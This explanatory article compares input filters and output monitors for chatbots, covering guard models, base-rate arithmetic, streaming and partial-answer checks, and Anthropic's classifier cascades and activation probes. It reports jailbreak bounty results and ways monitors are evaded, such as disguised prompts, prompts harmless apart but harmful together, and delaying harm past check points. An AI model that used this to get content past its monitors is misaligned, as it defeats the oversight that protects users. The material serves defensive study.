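# Why moderating a model's own outputs differs from moderating user inputs

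## What input filters and output monitors do

Companies that run chatbots train the underlying language model to refuse harmful requests, but people sometimes find ways around this training, and the model occasionally writes something harmful in reply to an ordinary question. Many providers therefore also run classifiers while people use the product. These are programs that sort text into categories such as "safe" and "harmful". According to BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, checks on inputs look for attempts to misuse the model, and checks on outputs are meant to catch unsafe answers before the user sees them.

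The generator is the language model that writes the answers. An input filter is a classifier that judges the user's prompt without seeing an answer. An output monitor is any system that judges what the generator writes, either during the writing or afterwards.

For a while, the same classifier checked both user inputs and model outputs. Automatic scoring of text is older than chatbots (Google's Perspective API, for instance, rates how toxic an online comment is likely to seem). In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described a classifier that OpenAI built to check both the inputs and outputs of language models. They replaced the last layer of a small GPT model with eight output heads, one for each kind of unwanted text, such as self-harm or threatening hate. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected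 that no available tool distinguished the user's words from the model's, although users mostly ask for things and models mostly provide them. As far as they knew, nobody had treated prompts and answers as two moderation tasks before. In their example, a user asks a safe question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot gives an unsafe reply that suggests stealing one from a zoo. In-house testers at Meta labeled the prompt and the answer separately in 13,997 pairs. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three-quarters of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Changing the wording of the instructions switches the resulting classifier between the two tasks. Language models trained for moderation are now called guard models.

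### The path of a request

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how prompts and answers are checked in a chatbot built on Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out language models. The input filter first checks the user's prompt against every policy that the chatbot's developer has switched on, running the checks simultaneously to reduce delay. If the prompt breaks a policy, the user gets a fixed message that the developer wrote in advance, and no answer is generated. Otherwise, the generator writes an answer, and the output monitor checks it against the policies for answers. The user sees the answer unchanged if it passes, and otherwise sees either the fixed message or the answer with its sensitive details masked.

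AWS charges a developer more for blocking a model's answer than for blocking a user's prompt. When the prompt is blocked, the developer pays only for checking the prompt. When the answer is blocked, the developer also pays for generating and checking the answer.

Other providers handle flagged content differently. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a flagged prompt makes the request fail with an error, while a flagged answer comes back empty or cut short, with a marker giving the reason. If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft still lets the request through and returns the answer unfiltered, and only an error note in the accompanying data tells the developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can steer an answer without blocking it. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that when a classifier detects a likely attempt to get spam or malware, the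 company can add instructions to the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation). It stops the reply altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

Streaming complicates output monitoring but not input filtering. Chat products usually show an answer piece by piece while the generator is still writing it, so the developer has to decide whether the monitor scans each piece before the user sees it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. By default, the service holds back each chunk until the monitor has scanned it, which slows the reply a little. In the other mode, the service sends each chunk to the user immediately and scans it in the background. The monitor can still block the rest of a harmful answer, but the user may already have read the most harmful part.

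### What each filter has to go on

An input filter receives a complete prompt, but the model generates its answer word by word. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares three points at which a system can judge the exchange: before generation starts, partway through, and after it ends. A system that decides before generation has no answer to examine, while one that waits until the end has all the evidence but has already used the compute to generate the entire answer.

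When a monitor checks a response as it streams, the unfinished text is ambiguous evidence of whether the full response will be harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) gives the example of a half-finished sentence about what one would first need to make some compound, which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Besides the usual errors, the monitor can therefore interrupt an answer that would have stayed safe, or interrupt a harmful one after the user has seen the harmful part.

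Many moderation classifiers were trained on finished texts, which makes this harder. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, point out that some products apply such classifiers to fragments anyway. These classifiers tend to stop harmful answers late because they do better with more text. Li and colleagues built a monitor that scores every token (a word or a piece of one) as it appears and halts the generator after a set number of harmful tokens. Lowering that number catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones.

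Mishra and colleagues distinguish prompt harmfulness, which concerns what a user asked for, from interaction safety, which concerns what the user got. Prompt harmfulness is fixed before any model responds, but interaction safety also depends on the model, since one model may refuse a request that another carries out. Lenin and colleagues note that a harmful request can get a harmless answer, and the reverse. A model might respond to a request for arson techniques by explaining how investigators study fires, which is fine, or it might volunteer too much in response to an innocuous request and give a harmful answer. An input filter that blocks the arson request has classified it correctly, but may also have prevented the user from getting a harmless reply.

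An output monitor may need to read the prompt as well as the answer. Lenin and colleagues observe that whether a line such as "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends entirely on what the user asked. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic paired a classifier that read only inputs with one that read only outputs. Other designs use an exchange classifier, an output monitor that reads the answer together with the prompt.

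Inputs and outputs also come from different sources. Prompts come from strangers, some of whom are trying to get past the filter. Microsoft warns that third parties can also add to the input by planting instructions in documents that a model will later open. Outputs come from the model itself, which the company running the monitor usually knows a great deal about. Inan and colleagues noted that model-written text differs from human writing in style and length, and can cause a wider range of harm than the hate speech that older moderation tools mostly looked for.

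An output monitor may be closely related to the model it monitors. Anthropic reports that the classifiers monitoring Claude are themselves Claude models, some with special training and some with only a special prompt. The generator and monitor can share weights (the numbers set by training), training data, and the conversation they process. This might help monitoring. For example, a probe is a small classifier that takes the generator's internal activations as input. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes these activations as intermediate results that the model computes anyway and would otherwise discard. A monitor that reads only the text lacks this evidence. But the relationship might also hurt monitoring if a model judges its own output too leniently, if related models miss the same problems, or if a generator can get content past a monitor that resembles it.

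Suppose an input filter and an output monitor each miss one harmful exchange in ten. If their misses are independent, one in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same exchanges, one in ten gets past both, so using both catches no more than using one.

### How to measure a filter

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system raises a flag. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, along with a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI does not disclose the threshold that connects them. Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent text. Google advises developers to adjust the threshold until the balance suits their application.

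Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

Suppose a product handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 90%. The classifier flags 90 of the harmful exchanges and misses 10. The other 999,900 exchanges are harmless, so even a small false positive rate produces many false flags.

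| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | about 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | about 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | about 47% |

A classifier that is wrong about one harmless exchange in a thousand sounds excellent, and more than nine in ten of its flags are mistakes. Accuracy, the share of all items that a classifier gets right, hides this completely: a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time. For any base rate π, meaning the share of all items that are harmful, the general rule is

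precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

One harmful exchange in 10,000 is a plausible figure for the worst categories, but the base rate depends heavily on what a filter is meant to catch. When Markov and colleagues sampled the prompts that OpenAI's users sent, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. But about 3.4% of a random sample of traffic was labeled with at least one category of unwanted content.

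Published tests often contain a much higher share of attacks than real use does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of tools that look for AI agents under an attacker's control, and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They then recalculated the precision of one of their own detectors, assuming that 2% of sessions are attacks. It was 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for every true one. Even that figure was uncertain, because the false-positive rate depends on which harmless cases are in the test. When they changed the share of deliberately confusing ones, precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same point about defences against deception, and recommends reporting precision over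 a range of plausible base rates, since the true rate is seldom known.

Two more measures summarize a classifier's performance across all possible thresholds. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, which is why the detector with a precision of 0.076 could have a respectable-looking AUROC of 0.879. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, and it does depend on the base rate. Random scoring gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of harmful items, which would be 0.0001 in the example above. AUPRC is usually more informative when harm is rare, but Abbasi and colleagues caution against comparing it directly between test sets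 with different shares of harm.

On their own test data, Inan and colleagues measured an AUPRC for Llama Guard of 0.945 on prompts and 0.953 on answers, against 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service at the time. On these figures, answers look no harder to classify than prompts. But roughly half the items in the dataset were unsafe, and the test used the researchers' own definitions of harm, so we can't infer much from the scores about how many flags would be right in ordinary traffic.

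The consequences of 8% precision depend on what a flag triggers. If a flag blocks the reply, the system refuses about eleven harmless exchanges for each harmful one it stops. If a flag only sends the exchange to a slower and better classifier, an arrangement called a cascade, the false flags use some extra computing and the user may never notice.

In this arithmetic, only the base rate differs between prompts and answers, and it probably puts the output monitor at a disadvantage. If a generator refuses most harmful requests, fewer of its answers than its prompts are harmful. With equal recall and an equal false-positive rate, an output monitor would therefore be wrong in a larger share of its flags than an input filter. To match the filter's precision, the monitor has to use the information in the answer to classify more accurately.

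## Harmful prompts and harmful answers compared in 41,944 exchanges

An output monitor is worth adding only if the answer contains information that the prompt does not. In October 2026, Mishra and colleagues measured this extra information by sending the same prompts to seven language models and comparing the labels on the prompts with the labels on the answers.

### The prompts, the models and the labels

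The researchers drew 6,000 prompts from four public collections and kept each prompt's original label, malicious or benign. In AdvBench, a widely used set of test prompts, "malicious" means a plain request for something harmful, while in the collections from deepset, a software company, and xTRam1, a contributor to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it means a prompt injection. deepset's *How to Prevent Prompt Injections* defines an injection as a prompt that tricks a language model into writing something its provider clearly did not intend. For instance, an injection might get a customer-service bot to do some other job or reveal its confidential instructions. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, supplied ordinary requests.

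| Collection | Benign prompts | Malicious prompts | Meaning of "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0 | 520 | harmful request |
| deepset | 398 | 258 | prompt injection |
| xTRam1 | 1,200 | 2,400 | prompt injection |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,224 | 0 | |
| Total | 2,822 | 3,178 | |

Seven models answered every prompt: three of Google's Gemma models, two of Meta's Llama models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. They range from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and all are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether each answer complied with a malicious intent. The team dropped 56 prompt-answer pairs for which the judgment was unclear, leaving 41,944.

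Since one AI model, the judge, supplied nearly all the answer labels, the researchers had two people label 1,050 of the pairs, 150 from each generator. The judge's labels matched the first annotator's on 95.4% of these pairs and the second's on 92.6%, about as often as the two annotators' labels matched each other (92.6%). But the second annotator labeled only 103 answers harmful, compared with 161 for the first and 163 for the judge. By the second annotator's standard, the whole corpus would probably contain fewer harmful answers than the judge's labels indicate.

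### How far the labels disagree

The prompt's label matched the answer's label in 50.46% of pairs. Some of those matches would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this corpus, 53% of the prompts are malicious and 3.66% of the answers are harmful. If the prompt and answer labels were unrelated, both would be "harmful" in about 2% of pairs and both would be "safe" in about 45%, for a chance agreement of about 47%. The observed agreement is 50.5%, so kappa is (0.505 − 0.472) / (1 − 0.472), or about 0.06.

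The prompt label is more useful than this rate of agreement suggests. Over half of the prompts are malicious and very few answers are harmful, so most malicious prompts must have harmless answers, and each of those pairs counts as a disagreement. Even if every harmful answer had followed a malicious prompt, the labels could have agreed on no more than about 50.7% of pairs, which is close to the actual figure. The published totals imply that only about 35 to 65 of the 1,535 harmful answers followed a benign prompt.

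The prompt label predicts harmful answers with a recall above 95% and a precision just under 7%. An input filter that blocked every malicious prompt in the corpus would have prevented nearly all the harmful answers and roughly 20,700 harmless ones.

The outcome also depended on which model received the prompt. Only 509 prompts, or 8.5%, drew a harmful answer from any of the seven generators. Of these, 159 drew one from exactly one generator and 18 from all seven. Another 43 drew harmful answers from all three Gemma models and no others, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to the training data and methods that models in a family share. Larger models were not consistently safer. The larger Llama and Qwen models gave fewer harmful answers than the smaller models in their families, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had the lowest rate, at 1.5%, but the largest Gemma model had the highest,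 at 6.2%.

An input filter that treated all seven generators alike could prevent every harmful answer only by blocking all 509 prompts for every generator. It would block about 3,560 exchanges, of which 1,535 were harmful, so its precision would be at most 43%. A company that runs a single model has an easier task because it can tune its filter to the prompts that draw harmful answers from that model, though it may have to retune the filter after each update. Amazon Bedrock is closer to the seven-generator case, since AWS lets developers attach the same set of filters to any text model on the service.

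### What a classifier gains from the answer

Mishra and colleagues next trained five existing classifiers to predict the judge's verdicts. DeBERTa-v3 and Prompt-Guard-2 are small models built to detect attacks in prompts. Llama Guard 3 (a successor to the original Llama Guard) and WildGuard are guard models with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, respectively. LAYA is a text encoder with a small component on top that makes the decision.

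All five received both the prompt and the full answer during training. The researchers then tested them on 6,998 new pairs, once with the answer and once without it, and chose a separate threshold for each condition.

| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, with answer | Precision, prompt only | Precision, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.071 | 0.749 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.478 | 0.603 |
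| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.490 | 0.576 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.465 | 0.644 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 0.459 | 0.613 |

Random scoring would give an AUPRC of about 0.036 on this test, so Llama Guard did little better than guessing when it saw only the prompt. About 249 of the test pairs were harmful. Llama Guard caught about 212 of them from the prompt alone, but it also wrongly flagged nearly 2,800 harmless pairs, or 13 for each correct flag. When it also saw the answer, it caught about 218 and wrongly flagged only about 73.

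The other four classifiers gained between 0.19 and 0.31 in AUPRC. Adding the answer reduced the share of harmless exchanges among those they flagged from more than half to about four in ten.

Llama Guard's rise from 0.052 on prompts alone to 0.885 with answers probably exaggerates the value of the answer. The researchers trained it to use answers and then took them away. They never trained a classifier on prompts alone, so the low score is weak evidence of how well one would have done. The other four reached at least ten times the random score from the prompt alone, so prompts clearly carry some signal, and a dedicated input filter might extract more of it. The smaller gains of those four are a better guide to what the answer adds, though even those may be too high.

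How much the answer helps also depends on the classifier. Before the extra training, WildGuard's AUPRC rose from 0.041 to 0.615 when it received the answer, and Llama Guard's rose from 0.037 to 0.252. The other three classifiers hardly improved. None of the five had a precision much above 0.50, so a developer who used one unchanged would have seen about one false flag, or more, for each correct one.

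A precision of 75% would not carry over to ordinary traffic, where harm is rarer. Llama Guard's false-positive rate when given the answer works out at about 1.1%. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct, unless ordinary traffic proved much easier to classify.

### Deciding partway through an answer

All the results so far use finished answers. To find out how early an answer can be judged, Mishra and colleagues gave the same classifiers only the first 10% of each answer, then 20%, and so on. With 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the AUPRC they had with all of it. For four of the five, most of the gain over seeing no answer came within the first 10%. Llama Guard's AUPRC rose more slowly, from about 0.05 with no answer to 0.78 at 30% and 0.885 with the full answer.

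The likely reason is that the start of a model's answer tends to show whether it will comply. In the researchers' example, a user asks how to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password. One model begins by saying it can't help, and another begins with "Sure!" and a list of steps.

Mishra and colleagues propose using this for partial generation. The system starts answering every prompt, a classifier checks the text at a few points, and the system stops if the answer turns harmful. The main advantage over blocking prompts is that someone who sends an alarming prompt still gets an answer if that answer is harmless. The main advantage over checking finished answers is speed, because the user can start reading before the answer is complete.

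Stopping harmful answers partway saves little computing because only 3.66% of the answers in the corpus were harmful. If they were about as long as the rest, cutting each one off at 30% would reduce the total text generated by less than 3%. An input filter that blocked all the malicious prompts would reduce it by about half, though nearly all the text it prevented would be harmless.

The researchers scored the classifiers at fixed points and did not run a complete system that repeatedly decides whether to let an answer continue. Each additional check is another chance to stop a harmless answer by mistake, so a good score at the 30% mark does not guarantee that early stopping will work well. Li and colleagues did run such a system. A 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on finished answers correctly passed 93% of harmless answers when it judged them whole, but only 63% when it judged them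 token by token. Early stopping can evidently work well with a monitor trained for unfinished text. Theirs, which was the same size, passed 98% of harmless answers and stopped about half of the harmful ones within their first 10% and more than 80% within their first 30%.

An early verdict can also miss harm that begins late. Lenin and colleagues describe a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns, several paragraphs in, into instructions for making the chemical. Such cases may be scarce in the data researchers use. When Lenin and colleagues collected 144,721 harmful answers to train a monitor, 97.8% were harmful from the first token. Classifiers tested on data like that will seem to detect harm quickly because the harm almost always begins at the start.

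Training on the same data led the monitor to rely on the prompt even when it had the answer as well. Lenin and colleagues tested it on 332 pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which one answer turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The monitor flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged the safe answer alone. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. Mishra and colleagues' corpus gives some protection against this shortcut, because 491 of its prompts drew harmful answers from some generators and not from others. A classifier that ignored the answers would get many of those exchanges wrong.

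As with any streamed answer, the user may see some harmful text before a check stops it. To limit this, Mishra and colleagues suggest holding back the opening until the first check and keeping input filters for the most severe categories. They also warn that an attacker who knew where the checks fell could try to delay the harmful part until after them.

### Other prompts and other models

Most of the malicious prompts in the corpus (2,658 of 3,178) are injections rather than requests for harmful content, which weakens the main comparison between prompts and answers. If an injection makes a customer-service bot write a poem, the attack has succeeded and the prompt is correctly labeled malicious, but the answer is harmless. The two labels differ because they measure different things, and a company might still have good reason to block the prompt.

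A study without injections found a similar gap, however. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) examined 1,250 exchanges with two OpenAI models, gpt-4 and gpt-5.1, with content filters switched off. Trained annotators at Microsoft wrote the prompts to cover sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity, from safe to high. They rated each prompt and each answer separately. The answer was less severe than the prompt in 61% of exchanges and more severe in 3.2%. Only 12.8% of the harmful prompts received harmful answers, which is the precision of using a harmful prompt to predict a harmful answer. The other 87% or so received safe answers, compared with at least 93% of the malicious prompts in Mishra and colleagues' corpus.

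The two studies differ more on harmful answers to innocent prompts. In Hu and colleagues' data, 32 of the 141 harmful answers followed a safe prompt, so a prompt-only filter would miss 23% of the harmful answers, compared with 2% to 4% in the larger corpus. Part of the difference probably comes from how the studies defined harm. Mishra and colleagues' judge checked for compliance with a malicious intent, which an innocent prompt by definition lacks, while Hu and colleagues counted any harmful content, including mild cases. Of those 32 answers, 29 were at the lowest harmful level. All seven answers at the highest level followed harmful prompts.

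Hu and colleagues also found answers harder to grade than prompts, whereas Inan and colleagues' Llama Guard scored about equally well on both. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to grade the texts using written definitions of each severity level, it had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.92 on prompts, but 0.23 and 0.48 on answers. Harmful answers were much rarer than harmful prompts, which accounts for some of the drop in precision. Rarity doesn't directly lower recall, but two-thirds of the harmful answers were mild and may have been easy to overlook. Most of the errors on answers were false alarms, often over educational explanations or alarming words in a harmless context.

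The size of the gap depends heavily on the model answering the prompts. *SafeTune* (2026) tested four very small models on clearly harmful prompts. Qwen3.5 0.8B answered 74.5% of them harmfully and Gemma 3 1B answered 54% harmfully, while the other two, of similar size, rarely did. When a model answers three-quarters of harmful prompts harmfully, the prompt is a good predictor of the answer, and the user loses little if the prompt is blocked.

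Mishra and colleagues tested no closed or frontier models, and their prompts were all single messages from public collections. Developers may have trained their models to refuse some of those prompts, in which case new attacks would succeed more often. But for ordinary harmful requests, the gap between harmful prompts and harmful answers is probably wider with the best current models. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single-message harmful requests, and that safety instructions in its chatbot's system prompt improved the model's performance further. The same model can therefore be safer in one product than in another, and a label on the prompt can't show that difference. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at answering unsafe requests safely, including in severe cases where the danger comes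 from the wider context rather than an explicit request. An input filter that checks one message at a time has little evidence of the danger in those cases.

### Why companies filter prompts anyway

If most harmful prompts get harmless answers, blocking them looks wasteful. There are still good reasons to check them.

Blocking a prompt costs less than blocking an answer, and AWS's pricing reflects this. It also prevents harmful text from reaching the user before a monitor reacts. For a category such as biological weapons, a company may accept wrongly blocking many questions to get that protection.

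A prompt also shows what the user was trying to do, even when the attempt fails. Suppose someone sends fifty versions of the same dangerous request and the model refuses them all. A monitor that checked only for harmful answers would flag nothing, because the refusals are harmless. An input filter would flag fifty prompts from one account, possibly before the user finds one that works.

Whether a flag is a mistake depends on what it is used to decide. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. One type of monitor scored most refusals between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 for harm. The benchmark counts a flag as a false positive if the agent refuses as soon as the harmful request appears, because the agent never acts on it. That rule is right for deciding whether to stop the agent, but the same flag could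 be correct for deciding whether to investigate the user.

Microsoft uses flags in this second way on Azure OpenAI, its service for selling access to OpenAI's models. Its abuse monitoring looks for patterns in each customer's prompts and the model's answers, including how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. Repeated attempts to get around the model's safety training raise a customer's score because they suggest the behavior is deliberate. An automated reviewer, and sometimes a person, then checks the flagged material. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can end the customer's access.

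None of this requires blocking the prompt. A company can record the flag, let the generator answer and use the output monitor to determine whether the user sees the answer. But the count is only as accurate as the company's knowledge of who is asking. Microsoft also offers its customers a list of potentially abusive users with a score for each, but the list relies on an identifier that the customer's application sends with every request.

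## Anthropic's move from separate filters to one that reads the whole exchange

In January 2025, Anthropic used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, which seems sensible because one is often harmful when the other isn't. A year later, it replaced them with a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and answer together. Anthropic paid people to attack both systems, so the results give some idea of how much access to the prompt helps a monitor.

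### Two classifiers that worked separately

Anthropic built the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Jailbreaks are prompting methods that get around a model's safety training. The company worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, because someone without expertise could use one at every step of a long technical process.

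The researchers first wrote a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. For example, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement says that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. A language model without safety training then wrote prompts on the topics in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to each prompt. The researchers created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless examples from contractors to reduce false alarms. To cover a new danger, they could edit the constitution and generate more examples.

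The classifiers were two Claude models fine-tuned on this data. The input filter classified the whole prompt. The output monitor read only the answer and estimated, at every token, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If any estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer there. During training, the researchers compared each estimate with the label of the finished answer, so the monitor learned to predict harm from a partial answer.

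Anthropic's researchers knew that the output filter couldn't properly assess an answer that made sense only alongside its prompt, so they trained the input filter to block prompts that asked for such answers.

The best-known figures for this system come from two versions. In the first test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site, which made it unusable in a product. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the share of traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, too few to rule out chance. This version cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a week-long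 public trial in February 2025, four of 339 serious participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The researchers also measured how much each classifier contributed to the prototype, using a sample of the participants' prompts. With only its own safety training, the generator gave harmful answers to about 14% of these prompts. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output monitor reduced it to 0.5%. The input filter accounts for the larger drop, but it was added first, so it was credited with any attacks that both classifiers would have caught.

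### Reading the answer together with the prompt

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Anthropic reports further attacks against a system with separate filters. The attackers exploited a general weakness of separate filters, which can miss prompts and answers that look harmless apart but are harmful together. Training the input filter to block suspicious prompts had evidently not been enough.

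Disguising a request tends to make the answer worse, which gives some protection. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. It scored 32.3% and 49% under two disguises that attackers had used. Anthropic was not much reassured by this, because the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the quality of answers less.

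The exchange classifier first judges the prompt alone, as an input filter does. As the generator writes, the classifier reads each new batch of tokens in the context of the prompt and the answer so far, and it can stop the answer at any point. It stores its computations on the earlier text so it doesn't have to repeat them. Anthropic gave its existing input filter the answer as well as the prompt, and found that this worked without training a new model.

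To compare the two designs, Anthropic offered bounties for attacks that worked on eight test questions about weapons. It counted an attack as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The separate filters had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, so the rate fell by about half. Four of the 13 attacks on the separate filters worked on all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours to find them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

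This is weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests, because the two systems had only 15 failures between them. If they were equally robust and failures came at random, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time.

Besides what the monitor could read, the systems differed in the model they protected and the size of the monitor. The separate filters protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. Anthropic doubts that this mattered much, because its earlier work indicated that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. However, the new system used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to read the answers, while the old one used a smaller model. Anthropic had already found in 2025 that larger classifiers generally catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate, so some of the improvement could have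 come from the larger model rather than from access to the prompt. Running the same classifier on the same answers, with and without the prompts, would have separated the two explanations.

### Screening cheaply before looking closely

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the separate filters because it used a larger monitor. Anthropic reduced the cost with a cascade of two exchange classifiers, in which a small one reads every exchange and a larger one makes the final decision on suspicious ones.

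If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

cost per exchange = c₁ + e × c₂.

The first stage of Anthropic's cascade used about a third as much compute as the second and sent about 10% of exchanges on to it. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units. That is less than half the compute needed to run the large second-stage classifier on every exchange. The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of the cascade's total.

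The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but the cascade accounted for only part of that saving. Anthropic had also switched to a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and made the software more efficient, and these two changes alone cut compute threefold.

A cascade can't catch anything its first stage lets through, so Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its own earlier tests. With this setting, the cascade had 5 serious failures in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the exchange classifier's rate. No participant in the bounty program found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

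The formula also shows that to reduce compute much further, Anthropic needed a first stage that used far less of it. Even if the existing first stage had passed nothing on, total compute would have fallen only from 0.433 to 0.333.

### A probe as the first stage

A probe needs almost no extra computation because it reuses the generator's activations. Anthropic estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

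At each token t, the probe takes the activations from every layer of the generator as one long list of numbers, hₜ. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

zₜ = a · hₜ + b.

Here a is the list of weights, b is the constant, and zₜ is the raw score. A standard function, σ, turns the raw score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, −3 becomes about 5%, and +3 becomes about 95%.

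One odd word can produce a high score, and a single flag is enough to interrupt an answer. During training, Anthropic therefore averaged the scores over a window of 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

The average is high only if the probe finds signs of harm in several tokens close together. Much shorter and much longer windows worked less well. In use, the probe keeps a running average that favors recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

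The other change concerned what the probe should learn from the harmless opening of a harmful answer. Suppose two answers begin with the same innocent paragraph, and then one turns harmful. The training data has only one label for each complete exchange. Ordinary training would push the probe toward "harmful" on the paragraph in one case and "harmless" in the other, so it would settle near 50% on text that is perfectly innocent. Anthropic avoided this by giving each position a weight in the training error:

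wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / (the sum of exp(z̄) over all positions).

A position with an average score of +3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with −3. In a harmful exchange, scoring the innocent opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the error, provided that the probe gives a high score once the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, any position with a high score dominates the error, so training strongly discourages confident false alarms.

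Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. It caught more of them than the small first-stage classifier and nearly as many as the large one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either classifier.

The probe was most useful when combined with a separate classifier. Averaging its scores with those of the large classifier caught clearly more attacks than either did alone, whereas combining the large and small classifiers helped only modestly. This is probably because the two classifiers read the same text and ranked the exchanges similarly. The probe was trained on the same examples but read the generator's activations, and its rankings were less like theirs. That lower correlation doesn't mean the misses were independent, however. Anthropic also chose the mixing proportions on the test data, which makes the combinations look slightly better than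 they are, although a plain average of the probe and the large classifier did almost as well.

Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to evade, since an attacker can shape what a model writes more easily than its internal activations. Google DeepMind's results are less encouraging. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. When another model rewrote these prompts as stories, the probe they chose missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. These probes classified only prompts, so the figures may not apply to answers.

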